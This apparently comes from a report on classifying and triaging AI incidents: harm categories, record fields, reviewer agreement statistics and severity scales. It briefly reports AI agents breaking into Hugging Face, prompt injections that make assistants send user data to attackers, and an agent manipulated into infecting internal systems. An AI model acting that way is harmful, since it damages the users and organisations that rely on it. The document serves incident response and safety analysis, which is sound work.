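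A response team can avoid this by classifying each incident only by what the system produced or did that could hurt someone, and recording the method and cause separately. Natural-language misuse would then move from the harm categories to a note in the incident record. Self-harm, redefined as output that encourages it, remains a category because the person in danger is usually the user, and someone may need to reach them quickly.

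The comparison also needs a category for false information. Misinformation accounts for 84 of Carnegie Mellon's 499 incidents, and an invented drug dose fits none of the other categories.

The five categories below are an original synthesis of these lists. No organisation has adopted them, and nobody has tested how consistently people would apply them. An "other" category is still necessary, and it would hold some large groups of incidents. Carnegie Mellon's 499 incidents include 69 in which people lost intellectual property or rights over their likeness. Some of those are deepfakes, which count as targeted content, but disputes over copyrighted training data would stay under "other" unless a team handles enough of them to justify a sixth category. An incident counts if the harm has happened or plausibly could, and the team records which, as in CSET's framework.

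| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous help | Did the system make it significantly easier for someone to cause serious harm to others? | A workable poison recipe |
| Targeted content | Does the output degrade, threaten, impersonate or defame an identifiable person or group? | The sexualised images made with Grok |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Did the system encourage a user to hurt themselves, or feed a delusion that put them in danger? | The conduct alleged in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide |
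| False information | Could someone come to serious harm by believing a false statement that the system presented as fact? | An invented drug dose |
| Harmful action | Did the system itself take a step that damaged someone's money, property, systems or safety? | The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |

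## How can one record hold several labels, and do reviewers agree on them?

A harm category such as "targeted content" describes what an AI system produced, but not who asked for it, why no safeguard stopped it or who was hurt. An incident record can keep those details in separate fields. The extra fields are only useful if two people who read about the same incident would fill them in similarly. On the evidence so far, reviewers agree fairly well about harms, a little less well about causes, and seldom about every label at once.

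### Why one list is not enough

The same harm can have different causes. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and coded the harm separately from the main failure behind it. In 447 incidents, the harm was sexualisation or sexual exploitation. The most common main failure in that group was "contextual norms violation" (138 incidents), meaning that someone put a system into a setting where it broke ordinary expectations about safety or age. The main failure was malicious use in another 100 incidents and failure to comply with rules in 78.

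A team that had only the label "malicious use" would find fewer than a quarter of these cases. It would find them all with the label "sexualisation" alone, but couldn't tell whether each one calls for banning a user or redesigning a product.

One incident can also have several causes. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Because nobody was injured, Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms. They coded the main failure as unreliable detection, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. The detector made an ordinary mistake, and most of the harm came from the procedure for responding to its alarms.

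Intent also needs its own field. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, label a user's intent separately from the content of a conversation (*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, 2026). If someone asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker and it refuses, there is harmful intent but no harmful content. If someone asks for a summary of a forum thread and the thread is full of abuse, there may be harmful content without harmful intent. A single label would not show whether the problem was the user or the output.

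### A record with eight fields

Existing schemes supply most of the fields. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy covers who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. MIT's AI Incident Tracker now applies this taxonomy to actual incidents.

The "goals, methods, failures" scheme, which Pittaras and McGregor wrote for the AI Incident Database, is more technical. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, an analyst records what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used and what technical fault caused the failure. The analyst also marks each label "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly the evidence supports it. This marker would be useful in every field of an incident record, since early reports are often wrong.

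In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which it intends as a global benchmark. The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its records have fields for harms, effects on people and the environment, economic context, the data, the model, the task and output, and the response. The monitor separately lists events that could plausibly have led to an incident as "hazards".

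Jiao and colleagues want the OECD's reporting framework to record more about the children affected, such as their age band and whether they used the system or only appeared in its output. Whether the person harmed was a user also matters for adults, because a provider can warn its users but may be unable to contact someone who only appears in a picture.

The table combines these ideas into one record, filled in for the sexualised images that people made with Grok. The combination is this report's own, and nobody has tested it.

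| Field | Possible entries | Entry for the Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Security property affected | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, none | None |
| Harm | Dangerous help, targeted content, encouragement of self-harm, false information, harmful action, other | Targeted content |
| Cause | User request, attack, weak safeguard, model error, faulty change, unsuitable use | User requests and weak safeguards |
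| Intent | Intended, unintended or unknown, for each party | Users: intended. xAI: apparently unintended, although it had foreseen such misuse |
| Role of the AI | Target of an attack, tool, or source of the action | Tool (Grok also published the results) |
| People affected | Users, people depicted, third parties; whether any are children | People in the photographs, including children |
| Setting | Product, audience, before or after release | Public threads on X, and Grok's own app and website, after release |
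| Realised harm or near miss | Realised, near miss or unknown | Realised for the people depicted; blackmail and grooming recorded as risks |

"None" is a better entry than a blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody checked. The cause field has to accept more than one entry. The companies blamed the users and the Canadian privacy commissioner blamed the companies, so a single-cause field would make the analyst take a side before anyone had investigated.

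Sidhu and colleagues see less harm in having several taxonomies than in having several definitions of an incident. A definition can create a legal duty, so conflicting definitions eventually have to be reconciled. Different taxonomies can answer different questions about the same event. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a record with many fields can easily end up mostly empty.

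### Several labels can muddle the totals

Stikvoort warned that letting one incident carry several labels can muddle a team's statistics. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They classified how companies, courts and regulators responded to AI incidents in the news, starting from an MIT list of 23 kinds of response and adding nine of their own. In the records from the AI Incident Database, the new kinds made up 1,556 of 4,218 labels (37%), but 907 of the 1,127 records (80%) had at least one of them. A reader could get a very different idea of how much the old list had missed depending on which percentage they saw.

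A team can avoid most of this confusion by counting incidents, not labels, and by never adding up the rows. "Of 100 incidents, 40 involved targeted content and 25 involved false information" is clear even if 10 involved both.

Jiao and colleagues treat causes more strictly, allowing only one main failure per incident, so the totals add up to 1,331. They mention contributing failures only in the cases they describe at length. As a result, the missing confirmation step at the school doesn't appear in any total. A team could mark one cause as the main one for its totals and keep the others searchable.

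### When do many outputs count as one incident?

Grok posted more than four million images in nine days. These could count as one incident, one per image, or one per person depicted. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since there is no agreed rule for when an incident begins and ends, or for how to count a failure that recurs across many people or many deployments of one model.

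The choice can change the apparent size of a problem by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Their sources gave very different figures:

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
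|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |

Two entries account for nearly all the harms in the second row. One draws on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas designed to promote harm. Each counts as one entry, as does an incident in which one person died.

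The OECD monitor can also record one incident more than once. Its software groups news articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may record a lawsuit filed months after a death as a new incident. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about trends, only three of the 77 entries for 2025 remained.

The last two rows show why even a good count can mislead. Harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but their share of the conversations in which users sought support fell from 60% to about 33%. On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published rates for ChatGPT to every chatbot.

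A workable rule would be to open one record for each failure in one product and enter in it how many outputs and people were affected. If these numbers are uncertain, the record can give lower and upper bounds, as Mengesha and colleagues do. If the same harm returns after the team closes the case, or has a different cause, the team opens a new record and links it to the old one. The Grok images would then be one incident with millions of outputs, and the "white genocide" posts of May 2025 would be another.

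This rule has a drawback for victims, because each person in a picture may need a separate takedown, and a single record could make their requests easy to miss. To avoid this, a team would have to keep every complaint as its own report, attached to the incident.

### Keeping old and new categories comparable

Separate fields limit the disruption when a team revises its categories. The field for methods will probably need revising most often, because technologies change faster than harms do. If one list mixed methods and harms, each revision could disturb every total. With separate fields, a new kind of attack changes the entries under "cause" but not the harm totals.

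Revising one field can still make its counts from before and after the change hard to compare. Popchanovska and colleagues published a table that matches each of their nine new kinds of response to the nearest old ones. For example, the old category "incident response and recovery" already included emergency shutdowns, while a new category now covers restricting or disabling a system. If "incident response and recovery" became less common after the change, the cause might be the new label rather than a change in what companies did. A team could estimate that effect by labelling one month's incidents under both versions.

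Language models have made it cheap to relabel a whole archive, which used to be too expensive for most teams. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used one of Google's smaller models to build a taxonomy from about 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms and assign every post to it. Those two steps cost $127. A team that keeps its original incident descriptions could relabel all of them whenever it revises its categories. It should also record which model assigned the labels, because a different model might assign different ones under the same scheme.

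### How to measure agreement

Two reviewers will sometimes agree by luck. If each of them said yes to half of all incidents at random, they would give the same answer half the time. Kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of incidents on which the reviewers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes.

Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 incidents is "targeted content", and then do the same for another 100 in which nearly all the answers are yes:

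| | Balanced batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 78 |
| Only reviewer A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only reviewer B says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 40 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the balanced batch, each reviewer says yes half the time, so Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. In the lopsided batch, each says yes 88 times, so Pₑ rises to 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79. Kappa falls almost to zero, although the reviewers agree just as often.

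Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. In the lopsided batch, the estimate is only 0.21, which gives an AC1 of 0.75.

Kappa is useful alongside AC1 when the rare answer is the important one, as it would be if most reports were trivial and a few concerned suicide. In the lopsided batch, at least one reviewer said no to 22 incidents, but both said no to only two of them. If those answers matter most, the low kappa is a fair warning of that disagreement. A study should therefore report raw agreement, kappa and AC1.

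### What the 2026 studies found

Four studies tested whether people agree about labels for AI incidents or harms. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on harms and causes with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

| Study | What the reviewers decided | Sample | Agreement |
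|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Main failure | The same 150 | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | The same 150 | Kappa 0.58 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Which of 32 kinds of response applied | 300 records | Kappa 0.76 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Whether a model's harm labels were correct | 60 posts | AC1 0.645, kappa 0.31 |
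| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a question about self-driving cars | Small sample, three reviewers | Average kappa 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a question about chatbots | Small sample, four reviewers | Average kappa 0.68 |

These numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the studies, because the reviewers had different tasks. The results from Jiao and colleagues are the most relevant to the eight-field record, since the same two people coded harm and cause for the same incidents. The two coders had the most trouble telling contextual norms violation from failure to comply with rules, and improper use from malicious use. Those two pairs include the three most common failures in the dataset. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about causes as provisional, and the count of 138 norm violations among the sexualisation cases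 should be treated with the same caution.

The coders used the worst-case flag when a report didn't establish whether harm had fully happened. The flag is the closest these studies come to a field that separates realised harm from near misses, and it had the lowest agreement of the three. A team should expect disputes over such a field and define it with examples.

Popchanovska and colleagues report the highest kappa in the table, but their annotators labelled responses to incidents rather than harms. The annotators also worked from a model's summary of each news article, so the test didn't measure whether they would agree after reading the article itself. Each annotator could give a record up to five of 32 labels. Their yes-or-no decisions on individual labels matched about 95% of the time, mostly because both annotators said no. They chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 of the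 300 records (27%). For one rare category, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was 0.17.

Rowe and colleagues gave their two reviewers an easier task, which was to judge whether all, some or none of the labels a model had assigned were correct. The reviewers gave the same answer for about 72% of the posts. Seeing the model's choice first may have influenced them, and it is unclear whether they would have picked the same labels from the full list of 59. Agreement was 0.645 by AC1 but 0.31 by kappa because the model was usually right, which made the sample lopsided, like the one in the invented table.

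Mengesha and colleagues found that reviewers can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. Agreement was higher when reviewers judged only whether the specified harm had occurred (average kappa of 0.80 for self-driving cars and 0.87 for chatbots) than when they judged whether an incident involved the right kind of system or user (0.67 and 0.51). This supports separate fields for harm and setting, although a handful of reviewers is too few to establish it. The OWASP incident analysis provides no evidence on reviewer agreement because only one person made its answer key.

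### The cost of more categories

Microsoft's concern that untrained staff will find extra categories confusing has some support. Berlin and Swanda cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul, which found that the number of categories and the intensity of training significantly affect agreement between annotators. Reviewers also have more chances to disagree when a record has more fields. If two reviewers agreed 90% of the time on each of eight fields, and disagreements on one field were independent of those on the others, they would produce identical records only 43% of the time.

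A few broad categories can produce more disagreement than several narrow ones, so cutting the number of categories doesn't always help. Berlin and Swanda had people label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of tests for AI safety, using definitions hundreds of lines long. Three annotators weren't unanimous about the user's intent in 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, but in 30.1% for "non-violent crime", which covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. A harm category called "misuse" would probably cause similar disagreement.

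The annotators often treated the categories as mutually exclusive, labeling a conversation "financial harm" but not non-violent crime, although both applied. A form with a separate yes-or-no question for each harm would discourage this more than a drop-down menu. Annotators also reacted to alarming words without applying the written rules, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target. Training might help with that, but a team would have to repeat it whenever the definitions changed.

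### What language models can and cannot fix

A language model can reread a long definition for every incident and answer each question separately. In the HarmBench test, three models from different companies did not all agree on non-violent crime in 84 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for the three people. The gap was much smaller for harassment, with 38 for the models and 43 for the people.

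This comparison favours the models. Berlin and Swanda wrote the definitions with AI help and refined them, on other data, by finding where models disagreed. They didn't refine them in the same way where people were confused. Cisco also sells AI security products, and the conversations were test cases, not incident reports.

Better definitions also helped models agree with each other. On a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 when given only a paragraph of guidance. With the full definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. A much smaller model still disagreed about ten times as often, so a team can't assume that the cheapest model will follow long definitions.

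The studies of incidents also found that the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues found a kappa of 0.84 between their model and one annotator and 0.88 between the model and the other, compared with 0.76 between the two annotators. Mengesha and colleagues found the same pattern, with average kappas of 0.69 and 0.81 between model and person, but they call their test a sanity check because it involved few reviewers and only one run of one model.

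A model can agree with both reviewers more than they agree with each other by giving answers between theirs. Its labels are then consistent, but not necessarily correct. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, and their agreement would hide them. People still have to decide what a category should mean, such as whether harsh criticism of a politician counts as harassment, because consistent labelling can't settle that.

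A model also can't supply facts that a report leaves out. Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign a harm to the individual child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents because the available reporting didn't support one. When Rowe and colleagues asked a model who was using the AI in a Reddit post, it was right in only two thirds of a very small sample, and the human reviewers also had trouble with the question. For fields such as intent and people affected, "unknown" will often be the correct entry.

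Models can also make an uncertain claim look certain. Popchanovska and colleagues had one model check 375 statements that another had extracted from news articles, and it judged 87% of them faithful to the source. Most of the rest had dropped the article's hedging or attribution. In a record of the Florida State University shooting, an error like that would present a prosecutor's allegation about ChatGPT as an established fact.

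## How is severity judged when lost records and downtime do not measure the harm?

A harm category describes the kind of damage an AI system did, but not the amount. An invented drug dose that gives one reader a headache would get the same label as one that kills fifty people. To decide which incident to work on first, a response team also needs a severity rating. Security teams have well-established severity ratings, but these mostly measure damage to data and systems.

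### How security teams rate severity

A security team usually asks how sensitive the exposed data is, what privileges the attacker gained, whether the victim had to do anything for the attack to work, and how long recovery will take. The team can often look up or measure the answers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites thresholds from an EU law for financial firms, which include more than 24 hours of disruption and more than 100,000 affected clients.

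Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems uses the first three criteria. If a prompt injection gets an AI assistant to send a user's data to the attacker without the user doing anything, Microsoft rates the flaw "critical". If the user has to click at least once, Microsoft rates it "important", even if the attacker gets the same data. The same two ratings apply when the attacker gets the assistant to perform privileged actions on the user's behalf.

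For other flaws, the rating depends on how the data is classified. Stealing a model is rated critical if the model is confidential, important if it is classified as "general", and low if it is public. Reconstructing confidential training records is rated important, but working out that a record was in the training data is rated moderate at most.

### Harmful content gets no severity rating

The bug bar classifies content problems only as in or out of scope, so a racial slur and instructions for a nerve agent can get the same status. Microsoft decides what is in scope by considering how deep the response is, how available the information is and how the user interacted with the system. An answer that names a toxin is shallower than one that gives quantities and steps. The interaction might matter because some users get a dangerous answer at the first request and others only after an hour of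 repeated attempts. Microsoft doesn't explain how to weigh the three factors, and they affect only scope.

The security half of Microsoft's bug bar can't easily account for harm to people who never see the AI's response. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the scheme, put a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker would see it, and gave a higher severity to responses that reached or affected other users. That makes sense for most attacks, because someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting him has harmed nobody else. But a poison recipe may endanger someone else even if only the person who asked for it sees it.

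General security scores have a similar weakness. For *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had three language models score 56 attacks on language models under CVSS and three other schemes, and found that the scores barely varied.

### What Microsoft would weigh instead

For incidents, as opposed to reported flaws, Microsoft advises teams to add four factors to the traditional ones, so that severity depends "not only" on the number of records:

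- **Domain.** A wrong answer about medicine is more serious than a wrong answer about trivia.
- **Affected population.** A chatbot that reinforces a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to a novelist testing a plot.
- **Nature of the content.** A fake nude of a classmate is worse than a rude poem about him.
- **Misuse potential.** Some outputs would help a person hurt others, and some would help very little.

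Microsoft gives no levels or weights for these factors, so two teams following its advice could rate the same incident differently. The psychosis example comes from Gomez and colleagues. They point out that AI developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk but don't use this information to rate incidents.

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of a toolkit for AI agents, sets severity levels. The top level is for agents that have harmed people or systems, and it requires a response within an hour. Its examples include discriminatory decisions as well as data breaches. A successful prompt injection that could cause harm but hasn't yet is one level lower, with four hours to respond. The workflow treats harm to people as seriously as a breach, but one unfair loan decision and ten thousand of them would both be at the top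 level.

### A trivia error and a wrong drug dose

Suppose a company's chatbot makes two mistakes in the same week. It gives the wrong year for a football final 100,000 times, and it gives a dangerously high dose of a common drug 200 times, each time to a different reader. One in 20 of those readers takes the dose, and everyone who takes it is injured. A simple estimate is:

expected injuries = times shown × share of readers who act on it × share of those who are injured

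For the drug dose, this is 200 × 0.05 × 1 = 10.

| | Trivia error | Wrong drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 100,000 | 200 |
| Rank by number of outputs | First | Second |
| Expected injuries | About 0 | 10 |
| Rank by expected injuries | Second | First |

A team that ranked incidents by output count would treat the trivia error as 500 times larger than the drug dose error. But the trivia error would have to injure one reader in every 10,000 to do as much damage.

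The share of readers who act is the least certain number in the estimate, because a company can rarely observe it. But it has little effect on the ranking. The estimate would be 2 injuries if one reader in 100 took the dose and 50 if one in four did, and both are far above zero. The output count is still useful for comparing similar errors, since the same wrong dose shown 20,000 times instead of 200 would be 100 times worse.

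### Scales published in 2025 and 2026

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from the AI Incident Database in 13 harm categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET's harm taxonomy, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge) and child sexual exploitation. A language model assigns the ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version in which the model listed the harms in the reports and then rated them in a separate step. The model was not given the reports' commentary in the second step because the commentary had caused errors.

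Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the CSET and Mylius scales for a survey of 272 experts. Four of their ten columns are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or moderately offensive | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
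| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive, or misinformation affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment, or incitement affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Coordinated attacks, or mass radicalisation | Data on over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
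| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of society or of shared truth | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

On this scale, the trivia error is level 1 and the drug dose error is level 2, or level 3 if anyone dies. If each of the ten injured readers had a 5% chance of dying, the chance of at least one death would be about 40%. The scale ranks the two errors correctly either way, but whether the dose error is level 2 or level 3 may depend on luck.

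The scale also has no level that covers a loss of $50 billion. The middle levels of its privacy column still depend on the number of people affected, so a leak of 900 patients' therapy notes would rank below a leak of 2,000 names and addresses.

The levels are also too broad to prioritize a week's work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied severity weights to self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025, but the weights did little to separate them because 96% were negligible or minor and only three were substantial. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 of 1,498 incidents (78%) in the MIT data were at level 1 for direct financial harm. Many of these probably involved no financial loss, because MIT counts "no reported harm" as negligible.

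OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which is meant for AI agents, gives finer scores. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. The traits fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × traits / 10 × threat) × mitigation

"Threat" is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw and 0.97 if someone has only shown that it works. "Mitigation" runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones, though OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional. In one OWASP example, an attacker gets an agent to infect internal systems. The flaw's CVSS score is 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum. The agent's traits add up to 9 out of 10, so the score rises by 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, to 9.9. Strong defences would multiply that by 0.67, lowering it to 6.6 and the rating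 from "critical" to "medium".

This formula can't distinguish the drug dose error from the trivia error. Neither is a security flaw, so there is no CVSS score to start from. If an assessor entered zero and gave the chatbot 2.5 points for its traits, both errors would score 2.4, or "low", because none of the ten traits concerns the subject of an answer or what a reader might do with it. CVSS's optional Safety metric wouldn't help, since it doesn't change the score. OWASP's system is better suited to harmful actions by agents, where autonomy and powerful tools make a flaw more dangerous.

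### Rare catastrophic misuse

Expected harm is a poor measure of severity when an outcome is very unlikely but very large. Suppose a chatbot gives a user workable instructions for a weapon, and the chance that the user kills 10,000 people is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, which would rank the incident below the drug dose. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 10, and the incident ranks above the drug dose. Nobody can tell from a chat log which probability is closer to the truth, so the ranking depends on a guess. The drug dose, by contrast, ranked above the trivia error under any plausible guess.

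In their framework for escalating incidents internationally, Gomez and colleagues avoid calculating severity by having three kinds of event trigger escalation before anyone knows of any harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work); and a developer's loss of control over a system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

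They justify such triggers when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. The second condition is hard to apply to weapon instructions, since most people who ask for them probably never build anything. A better argument is that missing a case could lead to thousands of deaths, which is far worse than losing some staff time to a false alarm.

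A trigger also works only if the incident gets far enough in the assessment to be checked against it. Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten incidents, including an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The framework's first step is to decide whether AI was a causal factor. Nobody had confirmed that the plotters used AI, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the framework excluded the case. This would be less of a problem for a company that can read its own chat logs.

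Another option is to rate what nearly happened. An older scale in the AI Incident Database gave the same rating to harm that "occurred or nearly occurred". This counts close calls but doesn't distinguish them from actual harm. Two ratings would be clearer, one for the harm so far and one for the plausible worst case. After researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5.

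The worst-case rating needs a scale that distinguishes between large disasters of different sizes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes six levels whose upper limits rise faster than exponentially. Its formula sets the first three limits at 21, 714 and 39,270 deaths before rounding, and its examples for these levels include a bad multi-car crash, a plane crash and the 9/11 attacks. By contrast, the expert survey's scale puts everything from roughly 100 to a million deaths in level 4.

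### Harm to dignity

The estimate for the drug dose counted injuries, but a woman whose neighbours have seen a fake nude of her may have no injuries. Gomez and colleagues faced this problem with the Grok images, which they report peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Under the scale's written descriptions, neither the images nor a cluster of cases of psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those ratings.

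Assessors still escalated both cases because the framework lets them group incidents with a common cause and rate the group as a whole. The written descriptions didn't reach level 4, so the higher rating must have come largely from the assessors' judgement of the total harm. I think that judgement was right about the Grok images, but another team could have followed the descriptions and stopped at level 3.

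Severity levels for different kinds of harm are hard to combine. In its expert survey, MIT FutureTech told participants to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible, so an incident rated 3 in five categories ranks no higher than one rated 3 in a single category. Adding the levels would be worse, because an incident rated 1 in five categories would outrank one rated 4 in a single category. A team could instead have a person review any incident that reaches level 3 in more than one category.

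### Harm that appears late

If a chatbot recommended a wrong dose that damaged the liver over several months, the first report might arrive before anyone felt ill, and even an accurate count of injuries that day would be zero. The team would have to rate the likely harm and update the rating as evidence came in.

MIT says its scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. Gomez and colleagues call such ongoing harms "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a mental health crisis. If the existence of such harm were enough to trigger escalation, it would do so every week, but if a single severe event were required, escalation might never happen.

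One solution comes from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose a chatbot company normally flags 700 of every million conversations for signs of crisis. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 26, so a rise to 900 would be a clear warning.

If the tolerance is based on the normal rate, a steady 700 never sets off an alarm, however bad 700 is. Gomez and colleagues also allow for fixed limits, but companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI reports signs of crisis, while Anthropic reports conversations that could disempower the user, so their figures can't be compared.

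### Judgement or scores?

Microsoft argues that severity frameworks can guide judgement but "cannot replace it", because security metrics alone cannot capture how much it matters who is affected and how. The problems with dignity and rare misuse support this, as does the way scores can mislead when people do arithmetic with them. Level 4 is worse than level 2 but not twice as bad, and OWASP warns users of its own system not to average scores or read much into the difference between 9.4 and 9.7.

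Giudici and colleagues measured how concentrated the ratings in each harm category are, without treating the severity levels as quantities. Environmental harm ranked first because almost all of its ratings are at the lowest level, while malicious content ranked last despite having the strongest tilt towards high direct severity. They caution that a high value doesn't mean greater severity. A manager who saw only the ranking could easily prioritise the wrong harm.

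The case against relying on judgement alone is that people apply it inconsistently. Microsoft itself lists inconsistent severity assessments among the risks for organisations that don't adapt, and Sidhu and colleagues note that triage is hard to compare between companies without a standard classification. Unwritten judgements are also hard to check afterwards, and a team may give too much weight to the incident with the most publicity.

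A written scale reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. In spot checks of the MIT tracker, Mylius found that the model's rating may differ from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. On a five-point scale, two points can separate "minor" from "severe". MIT now reports that the model's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other.

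Scores and judgement can be combined by having the scale set a starting level and letting a responder change it if they write down the reason. For the drug dose, the scale would give level 2, and a responder might raise it to 3 because many of the readers were parents asking about small children. The written reasons also help improve the scale. If responders keep raising fake nudes from level 2 to level 4, the scale's description of that harm needs rewriting.

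## What should happen between the first report and the closing of an incident?

When someone reports that a company's chatbot recommended a dangerously high dose of a common painkiller, the company must check the complaint, stop the chatbot from repeating the advice, find out why the chatbot gave it and decide when the problem is over. Microsoft's guidance covers these steps but doesn't specify how much testing is enough before a team closes the case.

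### How the company finds out

Ordinary security monitoring follows network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs, which all look normal when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose. Microsoft therefore advises companies to watch for unusual patterns in the outputs, especially after an update, and for jumps in user complaints, and to track the confidence scores of safety classifiers. For example, a classifier might block any answer that scores above 0.5 for dangerous medical advice. If the average score rises overnight from 0.1 to 0.3, the chatbot, its users or the classifier has changed, even though the classifier may still block nothing.

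AI providers check for harmful content in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen prompts and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that re-examine what the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs to find failures that the real-time checks missed. The wrong dose could get through every layer, because it looks like ordinary medical advice unless it is checked against the right dose.

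People therefore find many of these problems before monitors do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents in its other cloud services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Alarms from monitors were false 11.0% of the time for generative AI and 3.8% of the time for the other services.

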